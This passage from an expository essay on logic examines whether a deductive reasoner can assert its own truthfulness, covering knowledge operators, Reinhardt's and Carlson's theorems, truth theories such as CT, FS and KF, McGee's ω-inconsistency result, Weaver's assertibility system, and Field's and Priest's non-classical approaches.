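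In April 2026 a reader of Schwarz's essay made a similar suggestion about the knower paradox, whose self-referential sentence would take many lines to write out in full. The reader argued that someone can point to the sentence on the page and know that it is true without having in mind the claim it makes. Schwarz answered that such a sentence need not be so hard to grasp, because it can be rewritten to be only about the whole-number solutions of an equation. He added that if humans really cannot grasp it, the paradox still arises for any cleverer reasoner that can.

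## The view that a reasoner can assert it if it does not know which program it is

Christiano's reasoner asserts its truthfulness with a formula, Out_A, that contains a description of its own program, and it stays truthful by not outputting every consequence of its assertions. Other logicians kept the reasoner deductively closed but dropped the description of its program. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas that Gödel's theorems allow a mind to be a machine, as long as it cannot find out which one. Reinhardt proved theorems based on this idea in the 1980s. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved a conjecture of Reinhardt's, showing that a deductively closed reasoner can assert both that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which.

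### A symbol for "I know"

A reasoner needs a new symbol to describe its own output without naming a program. Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro independently added a *knowledge operator* K to the language of arithmetic. If φ is a sentence, then so is Kφ, which means "I know φ". The reasoner prints sentences of this larger language, and Kφ is true if and only if the reasoner prints φ at some point. Here "know" just means "print", and "I" refers to whichever program is printing.

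The reasoner can state its truthfulness as the schema Kφ → φ, with one sentence for each φ. This schema needs no truth predicate and, unlike the reflection schema, does not describe the program.

K also differs from Out_A because it attaches to sentences, not to their code numbers. The diagonal lemma therefore does not apply to it, and K alone does not yield the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If K did apply to code numbers, the earlier problem would return in a severe form. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* cites Richmond Thomason's 1980 proof that a reasoner believes every sentence if it believes in its own factivity, believes all logical truths, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it believes what it believes. The proof does not require the reasoner's belief in its own factivity to be true.

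The logician Samuel Alexander, in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, lists the conditions that a "knowing machine" should meet. Slightly simplified, they are:

- *Logic.* Kφ, for every logical truth φ.
- *Closure.* K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- *Arithmetic.* Kφ, for every axiom φ of PA.
- *Self-knowledge.* Kφ, for every φ that is an instance of Logic, Closure or Arithmetic.
- *Factivity.* Kφ → φ.

Factivity requires only that everything the reasoner prints is true. *Knowledge of factivity*, K(Kφ → φ), is the further condition that the reasoner prints Kφ → φ. A program that prints exactly the consequences of PA is factive but lacks knowledge of factivity. PA has no axioms about K, so K(0=1) → 0=1 does not follow from it.

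### Why it cannot also know its program

A reasoner knows that it has code e if it prints, for every φ,

Kφ ↔ Out_e(⌜φ⌝),

where Out_e is the output predicate of the program with code e. Reinhardt proved that no reasoner can meet the five conditions, know its own factivity and know its own code. Alexander's short proof supposes that there is such a reasoner, and derives the following lines.

1. G ↔ ¬Out_e(⌜G⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
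2. KG ↔ Out_e(⌜G⌝), because the reasoner knows this and knows only truths.
3. KG ↔ ¬G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. KG → G, by factivity.
5. G, because by lines 3 and 4 ¬G would imply G.
6. KG, because the reasoner knows the premises from which line 5 follows, and draws the conclusion.
7. Out_e(⌜G⌝), from lines 2 and 6.
8. ¬G, from lines 1 and 7, which contradicts line 5.

The argument relies on knowledge of factivity only at line 6. Lines 1 to 5 hold for any factive reasoner that knows its code, and they show that G is true. To know G as well, the reasoner must know all the premises, including line 4.

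Line 3 is the self-referential sentence of the knower paradox, which could not be constructed from K alone. A reasoner that knows which program it is can translate K into a predicate of code numbers, and the diagonal lemma applies to that predicate.

The proof uses factivity for a single sentence, G, so it doesn't rule out a reasoner that knows its program and also knows its factivity in a limited range of cases. Aldini, Fano and Graziani define a machine that knows both in one case.

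### A reasoner that knows it is truthful

Each kind of knowledge is possible without the other. For knowledge of factivity, let Σ be the axioms of PA together with the five conditions, and let S be the program that prints everything that follows from Σ. Factivity is in Σ, so S prints Kφ → φ for every φ. It remains to show that everything S prints is true when K refers to the output of S.

A direct proof that all the sentences Kφ → φ are true would be circular, because it would have to show that S prints only truths, and these sentences are among those that S prints. Alexander avoids the circle with a device derived from Stephen Kleene's "slash" operator, which Shapiro and Carlson adapted to knowledge. The device starts from a provisional reading of K, on which Kφ is true if φ follows from Σ *and* is true. This definition is not circular, because φ is shorter than Kφ, so one can settle its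 truth first.

On the provisional reading, every axiom in Σ is true.

1. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers.
2. *Factivity* holds by definition, since Kφ requires φ to be true.
3. *Logic* holds because a logical truth is true and follows from Σ.
4. *Closure* holds because if φ → ψ and φ are both true and both follow from Σ, then the same goes for ψ.
5. *Arithmetic* holds because the axioms of PA are true and belong to Σ.
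6. *Self-knowledge* holds because the sentences it covers belong to Σ and are true by lines 3 to 5.

If all the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them. The requirement that φ be true was therefore redundant, and Kφ is true exactly if φ follows from Σ, that is, exactly if S prints φ. The provisional reading agrees with the intended one, and S is truthful. S is also deductively closed, contains PA, and prints Kφ → φ for every sentence φ of its language.

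S even prints a statement of its own consistency, ¬K(0=1), which means "I do not know that 0=1". It derives this from K(0=1) → 0=1 and ¬(0=1). Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out, because ¬K(0=1) is not a sentence of arithmetic. S does not print the arithmetical sentence "the program S does not print 0=1".

To see why, take any proof from Σ and erase every K in it. *Factivity* becomes φ → φ, *Closure* becomes (φ → ψ) → (φ → ψ), and the other axioms become logical truths or theorems of PA. So if S prints a sentence of pure arithmetic, PA proves it too, and S does no better than the PA-printer in Christiano's game. Erasing K amounts to reading it as "it is true that". *The Rule of Global Necessitation* uses the same reading in its consistency proofs, and notes that it is available for an operator but not for a predicate of codes, where Tarski's theorem rules it out.

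### A reasoner that knows its program

For knowledge of the code, the list of axioms has to contain the code of the program that uses it. For each number e, let Σ_e consist of:

- the axioms of PA
- *Logic*, *Closure*, *Arithmetic* and *Self-knowledge*, but not *Factivity*
- Kφ ↔ Out_e(⌜φ⌝) for every φ, and the same sentences with K in front

By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that obtains its own code c and prints everything that follows from Σ_c. Here Kφ means "φ follows from Σ_c", which is equivalent to "C prints φ".

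1. The axioms of PA are true.
2. *Logic* and *Closure* hold because logical truths follow from any axioms, and because whatever follows from consequences of Σ_c is itself a consequence.
3. Every other axiom that begins with K has a member of Σ_c after it, and members of Σ_c follow from Σ_c.
4. Kφ ↔ Out_c(⌜φ⌝) is true because both sides hold exactly if C prints φ.

All the axioms are true, so C prints only truths and Kφ → φ holds for every φ. But C cannot reproduce this last step of our reasoning. By Reinhardt's proof, C would contradict itself if it printed KG → G for its own sentence G.

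The proof is easier than the one for S because no axiom of C asserts that what C prints is true, so one can check each axiom by looking at which sentences C prints. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) carries out the same construction for a richer system, in which K can appear inside quantifiers, the reasoner knows that it knows what it knows, and induction applies to formulas that contain K.

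C is a familiar kind of reasoner. If we replace Kφ with Out_c(⌜φ⌝) throughout its axioms, they become theorems of PA. C can report much about its own output, but like every consistent, closed reasoner that contains PA, it cannot print its whole reflection schema.

### Knowing that one is some program

S leaves open whether the reasoner is a program. Stating that it is one requires K to apply to formulas with variables too. Kφ(x) then means that the reasoner knows φ of x, for example that it knows that program number x runs forever. Let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists. If the reasoner is a program, then for each formula φ(x) there is a program e such that W_e is exactly the set of numbers of which the reasoner knows φ.

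The position of K in this claim makes a large difference, just as "I know that someone stole the money" differs from "there is a particular person who I know stole the money". *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) sets out three grades of the thesis that an idealized mind is a machine. In each row of the table, the reasoner also knows that it is truthful.

| Claim | Schema | Is it possible? |
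|---|---|---|
| It is a program | ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| It knows that it is a program | K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) | Yes (Carlson) |
| It knows which program it is | ∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) | No (Reinhardt) |

According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), Gödel expected that solving the paradoxes about truth and similar concepts would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Reinhardt's consistency theorem shows that the principles of epistemic arithmetic alone do not provide such a proof.

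Reinhardt had only conjectured the middle row of the table. Carlson proved it using two methods, which the published review of his paper, *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2001), calls the "stratification" and the "collapsing" of knowledge. His reasoner has more axioms than S, including Kφ → KKφ, induction for formulas with K, and the claim that it is a program. It knows all of its axioms, knows that it knows them, and so on.

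The slash device does not obviously work for these axioms. On the provisional reading, the reasoner knows φ(x) of a number if φ(x) follows from the axioms and is true. No program can test for truth in general, so it is unclear whether any program lists the numbers that meet this condition until we have shown that all the axioms' consequences are true. But to show that, we first need the axiom that such a program exists.

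Carlson's solution divides knowledge into stages. The stages are *ordinals*, which continue the natural numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after all the natural numbers, followed by ω+1, later by ω·2 and ω·ω, and much later by ε₀. No sequence of ordinals descends forever, so one can prove things about them by induction. Carlson replaces K with operators K^α, where K^α φ means that φ follows from the axioms that mention only stages before α. The factivity axiom for stage α then covers only axioms about earlier stages, so one can prove the axioms true one stage at a time.

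The last step is to remove the stages. A proof is finite, so it mentions only finitely many of them. Carlson showed that with the stages ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on, one can replace later stages in a proof with earlier ones and the proof remains valid. The reasoner therefore knows the same things about stages before ε₀ at stage ε₀ as it does at stage ε₀·2, and one can erase the superscripts.

The proof needs induction up to ε₀·ω and difficult results about the structure of the ordinals. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) proves a weaker theorem by elementary means, with induction only up to ω·ω. The reasoner still knows that it is truthful and that it is a program. But the theorem drops Kφ → KKφ, and the reasoner knows its own *Closure* condition only where K is nested no more deeply in φ than in ψ.

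### Reasoners that vouch for one another

Even if a reasoner cannot both know its own program and assert that everything it outputs is true, several reasoners might each know the others' programs and assert that the others are truthful. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, determines when this is possible. He considers an infinite family of reasoners T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, with a separate knowledge operator for each, so that any of them can output sentences about what any other knows.

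The answer depends on who vouches for whom. Suppose that the reasoners stand in an order that a program can list, and that the order is *well-founded*, meaning that nobody can go down it forever. Alexander proves that two arrangements are then possible, with every reasoner truthful:

- Each reasoner knows the program of every member of the family, including its own, and asserts the truthfulness of all those below it.
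- Each reasoner knows the programs of those below it and asserts their truthfulness and its own. It also knows that every member, itself included, is some program.

For reasoners that know all the programs, the proof that they are truthful is by induction along the order. The recursion theorem supplies a single number from which every reasoner can compute all the programs. If all the reasoners below T_i are truthful, then T_i's assertion that they are truthful is correct, and its other axioms are true for the same reasons as those of C. So T_i is truthful too. If the reasoners also assert their own truthfulness, this induction is not enough, and Alexander has to extend Carlson's stages to the whole family.

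In an order that goes down forever, T₀ might vouch for T₁, T₁ for T₂ and so on without end. No reasoner would vouch for itself, even indirectly. Alexander nevertheless shows that such an arrangement fails if the reasoners know some basic facts about ordinals. For this he uses numbers as names of ordinals:

- 0 names the ordinal 0.
- If n names an ordinal, then 2ⁿ names the next one.
- If program e outputs a name for every input, then 3·5ᵉ names the smallest ordinal that none of the named ordinals exceeds.

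Let the *height* of a truthful reasoner be the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by numbers it can prove to be names. Suppose T_i knows T_j's program and vouches for T_j. Then T_i can write a program that outputs exactly the numbers that T_j proves to be names. Since T_i accepts that T_j is right about them, it can conclude that 3·5ᵏ is also a name, where k is the code of the new program. The ordinal that 3·5ᵏ names is greater than all the ordinals those numbers name, because whenever T_j proves that n is a name, it also proves that 2ⁿ is. So T_i has a greater height than T_j. An infinite chain in which each reasoner vouches for the next in this way is therefore impossible, because the heights would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, and no such sequence exists.

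The argument also gives a new proof that a truthful reasoner cannot both know its program and assert that everything it outputs is true, at least if it knows these facts about ordinals. If it did both, its height would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

Alexander proves that, without the vocabulary for ordinals, the arrangements do work for some orders that go down forever. His proof gives no example. It shows that if the construction worked only for well-founded orders, then one could define well-foundedness using arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, but this is impossible.

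### Reading one's own source code

One may object that this view rests on too artificial a condition, since S asserts its truthfulness only because nobody has told it which program it is. By the recursion theorem, any program can obtain its own code, and a programmer can also show a reasoner its code.

Suppose a programmer tells S that its code is s by adding all the sentences Kφ ↔ Out_s(⌜φ⌝) to its axioms. This creates a different program with a larger output, and K now refers to that larger output, so some of the added sentences are false. The programmer can fix this by using the recursion theorem to write axioms that contain the new program's own code. These axioms would all be true if the program were truthful, but Reinhardt's proof then applies and the program contradicts itself.

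S can still read the text of program s and prove many things about it, including, for each sentence s prints, that s prints it. But besides leaving out "I am s", S cannot consistently print Out_s(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ. This holds even if S does not know that s is its own code, because Halbach's argument against closed reasoners does not assume that the reasoner recognises its own program. S asserts that whatever "I" know is true but cannot assert that whatever program s prints is true, although what "I" know and what s prints are the same sentences.

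A reasoner that does know its program must give up something else. It can give up deductive closure, as Christiano proposed, or knowledge of its own factivity, as C does. Alexander defends the second choice in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*. He distinguishes axioms that the reasoner trusts from axioms that are merely true of it. On this account, factivity is true of the reasoner, but we cannot infer that the reasoner knows what we prove using factivity. Our reason for saying that the reasoner knows a theorem is that it could follow our proof, and it can only follow a proof whose axioms it accepts.

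The main objection Alexander considers is that truth is part of the definition of knowledge, so anyone who understands what "know" means knows that Kφ → φ. He replies by citing a 1951 lecture in which Gödel distinguished objective from subjective mathematical knowledge. Experience might convince a mathematician that her mathematics is sound, even without a mathematical proof. She would then accept Kφ → φ while denying that she knows it in the sense of K. Alexander also rejects calling C a "believing machine", because we know that it asserts nothing false. He thinks a truthful machine that knows its own code could be useful even if it doesn't know that it is truthful.

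This is a reasonable defence of C as a model of knowledge. But it does not help C to assert its truthfulness, because a conviction that the reasoner holds on other grounds and never prints is not one of its assertions. Only S and Carlson's reasoner support a positive answer to the question Christiano's game raises.

### What K leaves out

Even their answer is incomplete, because S prints Kφ → φ for each φ separately but never prints the single statement "everything I know is true". That statement cannot be expressed using K, because K does not apply to a variable that ranges over codes of sentences.

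Carlson's reasoner comes somewhat closer, because its factivity axioms may contain variables. One of them is "for every x, if I know that program x runs forever, then program x runs forever". If φ(x) is the partial truth predicate TrΣ_n(x), the axiom becomes

∀x (K TrΣ_n(x) → TrΣ_n(x)),

which amounts to "every Σ_n sentence that I know to be true is true". As with the sentences T_n, this takes one statement for each level, and the statements cover only sentences of pure arithmetic.

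A more serious gap is that nothing S prints settles what K means. We defined Kφ to be true if the reasoner prints φ, but the axioms of S are equally true if Kφ simply means φ, in which case S's claim to be truthful is just φ → φ. They are also true if K refers to the output of a stronger program, such as the one that adds Con(PA) to the axioms of S and prints everything that follows. Carlson's reasoner does rule out reading K as truth. It asserts that some program lists the numbers x for which it knows that program x runs forever. If K meant truth, that program would list every x for which program x runs forever, and no program can do that. But Carlson's reasoner does not specify which program this is. Only the sentences Kφ ↔ Out_e(⌜φ⌝), with the right e, would settle that K refers to what the reasoner prints, and a closed reasoner that asserts its own truthfulness cannot have them.

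## The view that the reasoner needs a richer language or another logic

Neither S nor Carlson's reasoner can say in a single statement that everything it prints is true. That requires a truth predicate, which arithmetic cannot define, but a programmer can add one to the language as a new symbol T and give the reasoner axioms for it.

### A truth symbol for arithmetic

Let T(x) mean that x is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic. The axioms for T are the clauses of Tarski's definition of truth. For all sentences of arithmetic:

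- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true, and similarly for ∨ and →.
- ∀x φ(x) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n, and similarly for ∃.

Let CT (for "compositional truth") be PA plus these clauses and induction for formulas that contain T. CT proves that every theorem of PA is true, by induction on the number of lines in a proof.

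1. The logical axioms and the seven basic axioms of PA are true, by the clauses.
2. The induction axioms are true. Take any formula φ(x) such that φ(0) is true, and such that φ(n′) is true whenever φ(n) is. The formula "φ(x) is true" contains T, so CT has an induction axiom for it, and φ(n) is therefore true for every n. By the clause for ∀, ∀x φ(x) is true.
3. If φ and φ → ψ are true, then ψ is true, by the clause for →. So each new line of a proof is true if the earlier lines are.

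The result is one sentence about all the outputs of the PA-printer. Since 0=1 is not true, CT also proves that PA is consistent. A program that prints the arithmetical theorems of CT therefore does better than the PA-printer in Christiano's game.

The proof depends on induction for T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the clauses without this induction prove no new sentences of arithmetic. But if we add only the principle that every true disjunction, however long, has a true disjunct, we can prove that all theorems of PA are true.

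CT can't prove the same about its own theorems, because some of them contain T and the clauses don't cover those. Restricting the claim to arithmetical theorems doesn't help. If CT proved "every arithmetical sentence that CT proves is true", it would also prove that it does not prove 0=1, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. The programmer can add a second truth symbol for sentences that contain T, then a third, and so on. Each new system can prove that the previous system's theorems are true, but none can prove this about its own theorems.

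A reasoner that is not deductively closed can go further. Let A be a program that prints every theorem of CT and the sentence "every arithmetical sentence I print is true", without drawing any consequences from that sentence. The added sentence contains the truth symbol T, so it is not arithmetical. The only arithmetical sentences A prints are therefore theorems of CT, so the added sentence is true. With a truth symbol, Christiano's kind of reasoner can replace an infinite list of assertions with one, but this assertion does not cover the outputs that contain T, including itself.

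### Truth symbols that apply to themselves

To assert that everything it prints is true, the reasoner needs a symbol T that also applies to sentences containing T. The axioms then cannot include T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ, because the liar sentence would give a contradiction. The logician Vann McGee showed in 1992 that there are uncountably many ways to drop some instances and keep as many as consistency allows, and that many of them lead to false theorems of arithmetic.

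Logicians have instead looked for general principles. Two natural ones are:

- *Negation.* ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- *Iteration.* "φ is true" is true if and only if φ is true.

These two principles contradict each other. Let L be the sentence ¬T(l), where l is a term for the code of L. By Negation, L is true if and only if "L is true" is not true. By Iteration, "L is true" is not true if and only if L is not true. So L is true if and only if it is not true.

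The theory FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987, keeps Negation. It extends CT's clauses for connectives and quantifiers to all sentences of the enlarged language. It replaces Iteration with two rules: from a proof of φ, infer T(⌜φ⌝), and from a proof of T(⌜φ⌝), infer φ.

A program that prints the theorems of FS thus prints "φ is true" for exactly those sentences φ that it prints. But it cannot print the general statement that everything it prints is true. FS proves that 0=1 is not true, so the general statement would imply that FS is consistent. The same argument applies to any consistent, deductively closed reasoner that contains PA, describes its own output in the usual way and can prove that 0=1 is not true.

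### McGee's theorem

FS is consistent, but McGee proved in 1985 that theories like it are *ω-inconsistent*. This means that for some formula φ(x) the theory proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also proves that φ(x) is false for some number x. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version of the proof. It needs Robinson arithmetic, the rule from φ to T(⌜φ⌝), and three principles, all of which hold in FS:

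- If ¬φ is true, then φ is not true.
- If φ → ψ and φ are true, then ψ is true.
- If φ(n) is true for every n, then ∀x φ(x) is true.

Any sentence φ begins an infinite list: φ, "φ is true", "'φ is true' is true", and so on. We call φ *ω-true* if every sentence in its list is true. A program can compute the nth sentence in the list, so the theory can express ω-truth. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence γ that the theory proves equivalent to "γ is not ω-true".

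1. If γ is true, then "γ is not ω-true" is true, by the choice of γ and the second principle.
2. If γ is true, then "γ is ω-true" is not true, from line 1 by the first principle.
3. If γ is ω-true, then "γ is ω-true" is true. Each sentence in the list after the first states that the previous one is true. If they are all true, then by the third principle "every sentence in the list is true" is true as well.
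4. If γ is ω-true, then γ is true, because γ is the first sentence in the list.
5. γ is not ω-true, because otherwise lines 2, 3 and 4 would contradict each other.
6. γ, from line 5.

The theory proves that γ is true, that "γ is true" is true, and so on through the whole list, by applying the rule repeatedly, starting from line 6. Yet by line 5, some sentence in the list is not true.

A program that prints the theorems of FS therefore prints at least one falsehood, whatever set of sentences T stands for. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) calls the symmetry between φ and T(⌜φ⌝) in FS "very pricey" for this reason. In *Modes of Truth*, edited by Nicolai and Stern (2021), Lavinia Picollo and Thomas Schindler describe FS as "in a sense unsound". *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) calls the ω-inconsistency of a related theory of probability "almost as bad as full inconsistency".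 All the arithmetical theorems of FS are true, however, so a program that prints only those would not lose Christiano's game. But if a reasoner uses T to say that its own outputs are true, what it says about T should be true as well.

Stern also derives McGee's result from Löb's theorem, which makes the result a variant of Gödel's second theorem. Suppose we allow the inference from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on to ∀x φ(x). Then ω-truth satisfies the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem holds for it. By the first principle, the theory proves "if 0=1 is ω-true, then 0=1", so by Löb's theorem it also proves 0=1.

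### A reasoner that denies its own truthfulness

The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, keeps Iteration and gives up Negation. It is based on a construction that Saul Kripke published in 1975, in which sentences become true in stages, starting with the true equations and the negations of the false ones. A conjunction becomes true once both its parts are true, "φ is true" becomes true once φ is, and "φ is not true" becomes true once ¬φ is. Neither the liar sentence nor its negation ever becomes true.

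KF states these conditions as axioms, using classical logic. It has the clauses of CT for ∧, ∨, ∀ and ∃, now for all sentences, and separate clauses for negated sentences. For example, ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is true if and only if ¬φ or ¬ψ is true. Many authors add the axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation. KF with this axiom proves the liar sentence L:

1. Suppose L is true. L is the sentence "L is not true", so by the clause for such sentences ¬L is true as well.
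2. This contradicts the added axiom, so L is not true.
3. "L is not true" is L itself, so L is a theorem.

A program that prints the theorems of this theory prints both L and the statement that L is not true. PA proves that the program prints L, so the program also prints that not everything it prints is true.

This result is not as bad as it sounds, because all theorems of KF with the added axiom hold if T refers to the sentences that are true in Kripke's construction. On this reading the program prints nothing false, and it correctly prints that some of its output is not among those sentences. But T then means something narrower than truth, so the program has no symbol for truth, the property it was supposed to ascribe to its output.

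KF proves more arithmetic than FS. It can recover every level of the hierarchy of separate truth symbols below the ordinal ε₀, while FS recovers only the finite levels.

### Assertible instead of true

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver replaced truth with *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which in mathematics means a proof. "Proof" here means an argument that really justifies its conclusion, not a derivation in a particular formal system.

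Let Ast(φ) mean that φ is assertible, leaving out the corner quotes. The symbol applies to codes of sentences, including sentences that contain Ast. Weaver's axioms are:

1. Ast(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ Ast(φ) ∨ Ast(ψ)
2. Ast(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ Ast(φ) ∧ Ast(ψ)
3. ∃n Ast(φ(n)) → Ast(∃n φ(n))
4. Ast(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n Ast(φ(n))
5. Ast(φ → ψ) → (Ast(φ) → Ast(ψ))
6. *Capture:* φ → Ast(φ)

The logic is intuitionistic. Excluded middle, φ ∨ ¬φ, can still be used for sentences of arithmetic but not for all sentences that contain Ast. Weaver restricts it because proofs may refer to one another in a circle, so there may be no settled answer to whether a given sentence is assertible.

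Weaver justifies capture by requiring that a proof be recognisable as a proof, so that a proof of φ also shows that φ is assertible. He leaves out the converse, Ast(φ) → φ, which is called *release*. Release would guarantee that every proof is correct, including proofs that use release itself, and he regards this as circular.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that is equivalent to ¬Ast(N), "this sentence is not assertible". Weaver's axioms lead to the following conclusions.

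1. ¬N. If N holds, then N is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible.
2. ¬¬Ast(N), because N is equivalent to ¬Ast(N).
3. Ast(¬N), from line 1 by capture.
4. Ast(N) → Ast(0=1), because ¬N is short for N → 0=1, and axiom 5 applies to line 3.

These lines do not yield a contradiction. Adding Release would produce one, since Ast(N) → N and ¬N give ¬Ast(N), which is equivalent to N. With excluded middle for Ast(N), one could prove that 0=1 is assertible. If N is assertible, then 0=1 is assertible by line 4. If N is not assertible, then N holds, which contradicts line 1.

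### How the system verifies its own soundness

Weaver adds the axioms for Ast to any true theory of arithmetic that contains PA. Take PA itself, with intuitionistic logic and induction for all formulas of the enlarged language, and call all these axioms together the *main axioms*. The system V has the main axioms and one more, the *jump axiom*: every main axiom is assertible. V proves

∀x (Out_V(x) → Ast(x)),

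which means that every sentence V proves is assertible. The proof resembles the proof in CT that the theorems of PA are true.

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible, by capture.
3. If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ, by axiom 5. If they begin with universal quantifiers, axiom 4 lets one move these out of Ast and back in.
4. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of V is assertible.

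The theorem is a single sentence about everything V proves, including itself. CT has no such theorem. FS could not use the same method, because adding capture for T, φ → T(⌜φ⌝), would make it inconsistent. If ¬φ holds, then ¬φ is true by capture, so φ is not true by Negation. In classical logic this gives T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, which together with capture produces the liar paradox.

V proves that its consistency is assertible, but it does not prove that it is consistent. The following argument can be carried out in V. Take any number n. If n does not code a proof of 0=1 in V, then V can verify this. If n does code one, then V proves everything. In both cases V proves "n does not code a proof of 0=1". This sentence is therefore assertible for every n, so by axiom 4 "no number codes a proof of 0=1" is assertible too. Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out, because V can't infer Con(V) from Ast(Con(V)).

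### What assertibility does not provide

If V proves that V proves φ, it can conclude that φ is assertible, but it cannot in general infer φ from that. Weaver acknowledged this limit in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and said he wants an agent to act on "φ is assertible" as it would act on φ.

Weaver's earlier systems had a weaker form of release, a rule that lets one infer φ after proving Ast(φ). He omitted it in 2013 because it complicates the soundness theorem. If a proof of φ uses the rule k times, the system can conclude only that φ is assertible k+1 times over, as in Ast(Ast(φ)) for k = 1.

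V also proves the surprising sentence ¬¬Ast(0=1). If 0=1 were not assertible, then by line 4 of the argument about N, N would not be assertible, which contradicts line 2. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, obtained the same result in a later system and accepted it. Read intuitionistically, the sentence means only that we cannot rule out that 0=1 is assertible, and he regards this as the reason for not adopting release.

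The axioms for Ast do not require assertible sentences to be true. They hold even if Ast applies to every sentence, in which case V's soundness theorem is trivial. Weaver therefore proved a second theorem from outside the system. If the arithmetical axioms V starts from are true, V never proves a false sentence φ of arithmetic, nor Ast(φ), Ast(Ast(φ)) and so on. Consistent starting axioms would not be enough. For example, if the starting axioms were PA plus "PA is inconsistent", V would prove that it proves 0=1, and so that 0=1 is assertible.

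An observer who knows that PA is true can therefore rely on V when it proves that an arithmetical sentence is assertible. But V's soundness theorem does not amount to asserting that V is truthful, because someone who learns that V has printed φ cannot use the theorem to conclude φ.

### Keeping truth and weakening the logic

One can also keep T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence and revise the logic. In Nicolai and Stern's volume, Leon Horsten and Matteo Zicchetti discuss such a theory, which drops excluded middle for sentences such as the liar. One can consistently add to it the statement that all its theorems are true, then the same statement about the enlarged theory, and so on. Adding such a statement to a classical theory of truth often leads to some kind of inconsistency. With each addition, however, the non-classical reasoner still asserts only that the theorems of its previous system are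 true.

A weaker logic can also reduce how much arithmetic a reasoner can prove. Volker Halbach and Horsten formulated a version of KF in a logic without excluded middle for sentences containing T. It has the same arithmetical axioms as KF but proves fewer sentences of arithmetic.

The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), likewise restricts excluded middle, and he adds a new conditional, →. A reasoner that follows Field can assert that each of its axioms is true. To prove that all its theorems are true, it would also have to assert that its rules lead only from truths to truths. Field denies that we can assert this in general. For modus ponens, the assertion would be that if φ and φ → ψ are true, then ψ is true. Since "φ is true" and φ are interchangeable, this amounts to (φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) → ψ. Curry's sentence C is equivalent to C → 0=1, so if φ is C and ψ is 0=1,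 the formula reduces to C → 0=1. This is equivalent to C, and modus ponens then gives 0=1.

1. (C ∧ (C → 0=1)) → 0=1, by the claim about modus ponens.
2. (C ∧ C) → 0=1, by replacing C → 0=1 with the equivalent sentence C.
3. C → 0=1, from line 2.
4. C, from line 3 by the choice of C.
5. 0=1, from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.

Field keeps modus ponens as a rule but rejects the general claim that it preserves truth. He doesn't assert that there are exceptions, because in his logic one can reject a sentence without accepting its negation. Where excluded middle holds, as in arithmetic, he can still say that the rules preserve truth. But a proof of an arithmetical sentence may pass through sentences that contain the truth predicate, so this restricted claim does not show that all arithmetical theorems of his system are true.

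Graham Priest, in *In Contradiction* (1987), keeps excluded middle and rejects the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. He holds that the liar sentence is both true and false. He also holds that we can prove our ordinary methods of proof sound, and he accepts that, by Gödel's argument, the sentence "this sentence is not provable" is then both provable and not provable. A reasoner that follows Priest can assert that everything it prints is true and draw the consequences. It then prints its sentence γ from Halbach's argument, and also prints both that it has printed γ and that it has not.

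Priest holds that a sentence can be both true and false, so for him "everything it prints is true" and "it prints nothing false" are different claims. Priest's reasoner could therefore lose Christiano's game even if everything it printed was true.

Field has two strong replies to Priest. First, the contradiction about γ concerns whether a program prints a certain sentence at a certain step, which we can check by running the program. It is much harder to believe that such a claim is both true and false than to believe that the liar sentence is. Second, the derivation from Curry's sentence does not use negation, so accepting contradictions does not block it. Priest too must therefore reject the claim that modus ponens preserves truth, if he states it with a conditional that obeys modus ponens.

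Priest can still assert a weaker claim, that either φ and φ → ψ are not both true or ψ is true. This follows from excluded middle, because the premises are either both true or not, and if they are, modus ponens gives ψ. Field can't argue this way without excluded middle. However, in Priest's logic, Q does not always follow from P and "not P or Q", because P may be both true and false. So Priest can assert that modus ponens preserves truth in this sense, but he can't always use that assertion to conclude that ψ is true.

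Priest's best reply to Field is that we need an unrestricted truth predicate mainly to make general claims, such as "everything she said is true", when we cannot repeat each sentence. Field accepts every sentence he proves, and accepts of each that it is true, but he can't assert that they are all true. He also relies on some rules without claiming that they always lead from truths to truths. Field can answer that the role of a rule is to guide belief, so anyone who fully accepts the premises should fully accept the conclusion. This explains how someone can reason by a rule without claiming that it preserves truth, but Field's reasoner still can't assert that everything it prints is true.

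## The view that the reasoner should assign probabilities instead

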